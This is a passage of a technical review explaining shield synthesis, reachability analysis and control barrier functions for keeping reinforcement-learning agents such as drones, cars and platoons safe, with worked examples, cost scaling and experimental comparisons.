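Shield synthesis computes the whole verifier before the agent starts learning. The result can serve as a mask as well as a shield. The method of Alshiekh and colleagues is easiest to follow on a tiny grid.

Suppose a drone flies along a row of four cells with a wall at each end, and smoke fills cells 3 and 4. The drone is allowed to spend at most two consecutive steps in smoke. At each step it can move left, hover or move right. If it hovers, a gust may push it one cell to the right.

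1. A program turns the rule into an automaton, a simple machine with a fixed number of states. This one counts the steps in smoke as 0, 1, 2 or "broken". A clear cell resets the count to 0, and a third consecutive step in smoke breaks the rule for good.
2. An engineer writes a finite model of the environment, which lists the cells each action can lead to. Hovering in cell 3, for example, can lead to cell 3 or cell 4.
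3. The program combines the two, so that each state is a cell together with a count. Clear cells always have a count of 0 and smoky cells a count of 1 or 2, which leaves six states plus "broken".
4. The program treats this as a game in which the agent picks an action and the environment, as its opponent, picks the outcome. Working backwards from "broken", it marks every state in which each action could lead to a marked state. In cell 4 with a count of 2, even moving left leads to more smoke, so the program marks that state. A second round finds no others.
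5. In the remaining states, the program allows every action that can't lead to a marked state.

| Cell | Steps in smoke so far | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 0 | Left, hover, right |
| 3 | 1 | Left |
| 3 | 2 | Left |
| 4 | 1 | Left |
| 4 | 2 | None, the game is lost |

The program forbids a drone that has just entered cell 3 from hovering there for a step. Hovering would not itself break the rule, but a gust could push the drone into cell 4 with a count of 2. Without gusts, the drone could hover once but not twice, so the verifier needs the count as well as the position.

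In symbols, let W be the set of unmarked states and δ(g, a, e) the state that follows g when the agent takes action a and the environment responds with e. The allowed actions are

A(g) = { a : δ(g, a, e) lies in W for every possible e }.

For the water tank described earlier, Alshiekh and colleagues obtained a game with 602 states and computed the shield in less than a second. The program automatically derived both the 93-litre limit for opening the valve and the rule for low levels, where the shield opens the valve until the tank holds at least 4 litres.

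### What the game proves

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one allowed action. They also prove that no verifier with the same model and guarantee could allow more actions, because every action the shield blocks could lead to a violation in some environment that fits the model. The traffic verifiers in earlier sections lack this property, since they reject any action whose safety they can't establish with one or two standard endings.

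Minimal interference still depends on how detailed the model is. In one experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a simulated car drove around a block, and its shield received only signals showing which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The shield therefore had to treat a wall 5 pixels away the same as one 59 pixels away.

The proof also holds only while the environment behaves as the model allows. If the environment does something the model rules out, the construction counts the game as won by the agent and allows every action from then on. The agent in Fulton and Platzer's cruise control likewise loses its protection when something unexpected happens.

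Finally, the method enforces only rules whose violation shows up after a finite time. "Reach the exit within 30 steps" qualifies, but "eventually reach the exit" doesn't, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet might still do so. A drone could obey the smoke rule by staying in the clear cells forever and never reaching the exit. Könighofer and colleagues explain that a shield can keep the goal reachable, for instance by preventing the drone from draining its battery on the way. Proving that the drone arrives also requires an assumption about the agent, such as that it sometimes tries every allowed action.

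### Why the model has to be small

The method is easy to adapt to different applications. Alshiekh and colleagues used it for two grid worlds, the simulated car, the submarine game Seaquest and the water tank, changing only the rules and the model. All the computing times they report are two seconds or less. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations without changing the score.

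These were small problems, however. Könighofer and colleagues state that the time to solve a game grows only in proportion to its size, but each added variable multiplies that size. If a rule linked two water tanks, for example by limiting their combined inflow, the game would have about 360,000 states (602²). Three linked tanks would need about 218 million and four about 130 billion. According to the same review, the best current methods handle billions of states, so four linked tanks would probably be too many. If no rule links the tanks, four separate shields with 602 states each are enough.

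Rules also make the game larger. Alshiekh and colleagues needed 2 seconds to compute a shield for a 9 by 9 grid but only 0.6 seconds for a 15 by 9 grid, probably because the shield for the smaller grid also limited how long the robot could stay on a bomb. According to Krasowski and colleagues, the computation needed to check actions at run time grows exponentially with the length of the formula.

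Designers can shrink a model by leaving out whatever doesn't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination, but they can leave less out of a traffic model. The lane-changing agent of Mirchevska and colleagues reads 13 numbers, and allowing just ten values for each would give ten trillion states. Such coarse values would also make the shield more cautious, because it has to allow for rounding error. If the model rounds speeds to the nearest 5 m/s, a car listed at 20 m/s could be doing 22.5.

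### Shields for cruise control

*Shield Synthesis for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 overview, describes three versions of the method. Deterministic shields enforce a temporal-logic rule against every possible behaviour of the environment, probabilistic shields limit the chance of a violation, and timed shields use clocks that measure continuous time. Krasowski and colleagues list it as tested on adaptive cruise control. They report that both deterministic and probabilistic shields improved performance and reduced the experience the agent needed, whether the shields acted before or after the agent chose an action.

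Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020), in *It's Time to Play Safe*, tested timed shields on a platoon of cars. The agent controls the cars behind a leader, setting each one's acceleration to −2, 0 or 2 m/s², with a top speed of 20 m/s. Its reward is higher when the cars drive close together, but it is penalised if a gap shrinks to 5 metres or grows to 200. The researchers used the game-solving tool Uppaal Tiga to compute local shields instead of one for the whole platoon, so the game does not grow with each added car.

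They trained a separate agent for each number of cars and tested each in 1,000 runs. (The table's caption gives 10,000, but its average run times are possible only with 1,000.) No shielded platoon crashed:

| Cars | Crashes without shield | Reward without shield | Reward, shield added after training | Reward, shield in training and use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
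| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

With two or ten cars, adding the shield after training raised the reward, because most unshielded runs ended in a crash. With four cars, adding it after training prevented 13 crashes but lowered the reward by 36%. The shield has to allow for the leader braking from full speed to a standstill at any time. In the simulation, the leader's accelerations are random, and if they change once a second, the chance that it brakes ten times in a row is about 1 in 59,000. Because such braking is so rare, the unshielded agent learned to drive closer to the leader.

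For every number of cars, the agent did better when the shield was added only after training. This contradicts the ship study, in which agents that received their mask late missed more than half of their goals in dangerous encounters. Bloem and colleagues don't explain the difference and call for more experiments.

### Reachability analysis and barrier functions

Both of these methods work with equations of motion, so they don't need a list of discrete states.

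Reachability analysis computes which states a system could reach. One version, Hamilton–Jacobi analysis, assumes worst-case disturbances and can handle safe regions of any shape. Krasowski and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables and becomes infeasible above four. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables give 100 million points, and the six variables of the simulated drone in their benchmark would give a trillion.

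Set-based reachability analysis, which the motorway and city verifiers use to predict traffic, encloses the possible states in simple shapes such as boxes or polygons. For most kinds of shape, the computation required grows only polynomially with the number of variables. If it grew with the cube of that number, for example, going from four variables to six would multiply it by 3.4, compared with 10,000 for the grid. The shapes usually include some states the system can't reach, so the verifier rejects some safe actions.

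A control barrier function h assigns each state a number that is zero or more as long as the state is safe. The verifier accepts an action only if h doesn't fall too fast:

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. Suppose a car must stay at least 10 metres behind another, so h is the gap minus 10, and α is 0.5 per second. If the gap is 30 metres, the car may close it at up to 10 m/s. At 14 metres the limit is 2 m/s, and at 10 metres the car may not come any closer.

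This example assumes that the car can change its speed instantly. A real car needs time to brake, so a sound h would have to include the stopping distance. Krasowski and colleagues point out that finding h isn't trivial, especially among moving obstacles, and that the computation needed to construct one automatically can grow exponentially with the number of variables.

| Method | What engineers supply | How the cost grows with the number of state variables |
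|---|---|---|
| Shield synthesis | A finite model and a rule in temporal logic | Exponentially |
| Hamilton–Jacobi analysis | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | Exponentially, with a practical limit of about four |
| Set-based reachability | Equations of motion, limits on disturbances and a suitable kind of shape | Polynomially for most shapes |
| Barrier functions | Equations in which the action enters linearly, and the function h | Up to exponentially to construct h, but each check is cheap |

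### A comparison on motorway recordings

Wang and Althoff compared set-based reachability analysis with a barrier function on highD, a set of recordings of German motorway traffic. They had the car choose its actions at random and varied how far ahead it planned, from 0.04 to 4 seconds. The share of runs in which the car caused a collision or left the road rose with the planning period when they used the barrier function, but was zero for every period when they used reachability analysis.

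The result favours reachability for longer plans, but the comparison isn't quite even. The barrier method comes from Wang's earlier study and was designed for a single time step. Extending it to longer plans meant estimating the car's later states and solving the steps one after another. Only the reachability method allows for lane changes by other drivers, so some of the collisions may be due to the barrier method's poorer prediction. A barrier function with set-based prediction might have done better.

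Wang and Althoff also argue that their method works in arbitrary traffic, whereas barrier functions must be designed for particular cases. Their experiments cover only motorways.

Tailoring one step of a general method to the task can make that step much faster. In one study, the safety check includes a step that replaces the set of safe states with a simpler shape inside it. A procedure that works only for safe-distance sets kept 91.6% of the area on average and took 2.2 milliseconds, while a general-purpose procedure kept 90.7% and took 186 milliseconds.

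### Building less by hand

Several lines of research try to reduce the work of building a verifier. They differ in how much of the guarantee survives.

**Richer rules.** Ordinary shield synthesis works with true-or-false statements, such as "the gap is large". *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) extends it to formulas that contain richer data, such as numbers. A rule can then compare the gap with the speed directly, and the shield still enforces the whole formula.

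**Continuous systems.** *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* describes computing an exact shield as intractable for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Its method instead divides the continuous states into a finite number of boxes and samples points from each to see where they lead. Sampling could miss a dangerous point, so the guarantee is statistical.

**Learned models.** *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) presents a method that needs no model in advance. It builds one from the agent's experience during training and solves the usual game on it. This can prevent many violations, but there is no hard guarantee because the method can't detect a danger that nothing in its data indicates. The sampling method of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues keeps a guarantee, but only with high confidence.

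The train shield by Feng and colleagues adapts by updating its estimate of the braking rate, and its proof still holds. Könighofer and colleagues describe shields that tighten or relax the permitted risk as the agent learns. However, the standard proofs that an agent will eventually find the best policy apply to shielded agents only if the shield's restrictions stay fixed.

Solving a game on a finite model automatically determines whether a safe action exists. With continuous states, a program has to search for a counterexample, a state in which no action satisfies every rule. For example, if one rule requires a safe distance and another forbids driving below 60 km/h, the search would find that no action satisfies both in a stationary traffic jam, and the engineer would have to add an exception. If the program proves that no counterexample exists, the verifier will always have an action to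 allow, as long as the model is accurate.

**Rules written by language models.** If a language model translates the rules into formulas, as in TR2MTL, the shield enforces any mistakes in the translation. Synthesis can expose a translation that contradicts itself, because the agent would lose the game from the start, but not one that is consistent and wrong. For example, if the model had translated the smoke rule as "at most three steps", the program would still produce a shield, which would enforce that incorrect limit.

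### What each method trades

An experiment by Könighofer and colleagues illustrates how a strict guarantee reduces the agent's freedom. A drone had to deliver a package past buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that wind would push it into a neighbouring cell. They computed masks that permitted a collision risk of 0, 3 or 5% over the next 20 steps.

When the mask permitted no risk, the drone flew all the way around the buildings. When it permitted a 3% or 5% risk, the drone flew between them, slightly further from the walls than the unmasked drone. These two agents learned faster and earned more reward than both the unmasked agent and the one with the strict mask, but they had more collisions than the strict one. A small risk may be worth the shorter route when delivering parcels, but 3% would be far too high for a car with passengers.

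A verification method can also run faster by restricting the agent more than safety requires. Wang and Althoff count a state as safe only if the car can stay safe by keeping its distance. They exclude states from which it would have to swerve, because including them would require predicting the traffic further ahead. They justify this by showing that the set of states with a safe swerve is smaller on average than the set with a safe distance. But this doesn't show that little is lost, because the smaller set may still contain many states that the larger one lacks.

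The amount of detail a system needs limits the choice of method. A traffic signal has a short list of phases and a few clocks, so shield synthesis should suit it well. Cars and ships move continuously among other traffic, which favours set-based reachability. None of these methods easily fits line switching in a power grid. The 59 lines in Malik's larger test can be connected or disconnected in 2⁵⁹ (about 6 × 10¹⁷) ways, even before accounting for demand. That is too many states to list, so a designer would have to split the grid into smaller parts or check only a few steps ahead.
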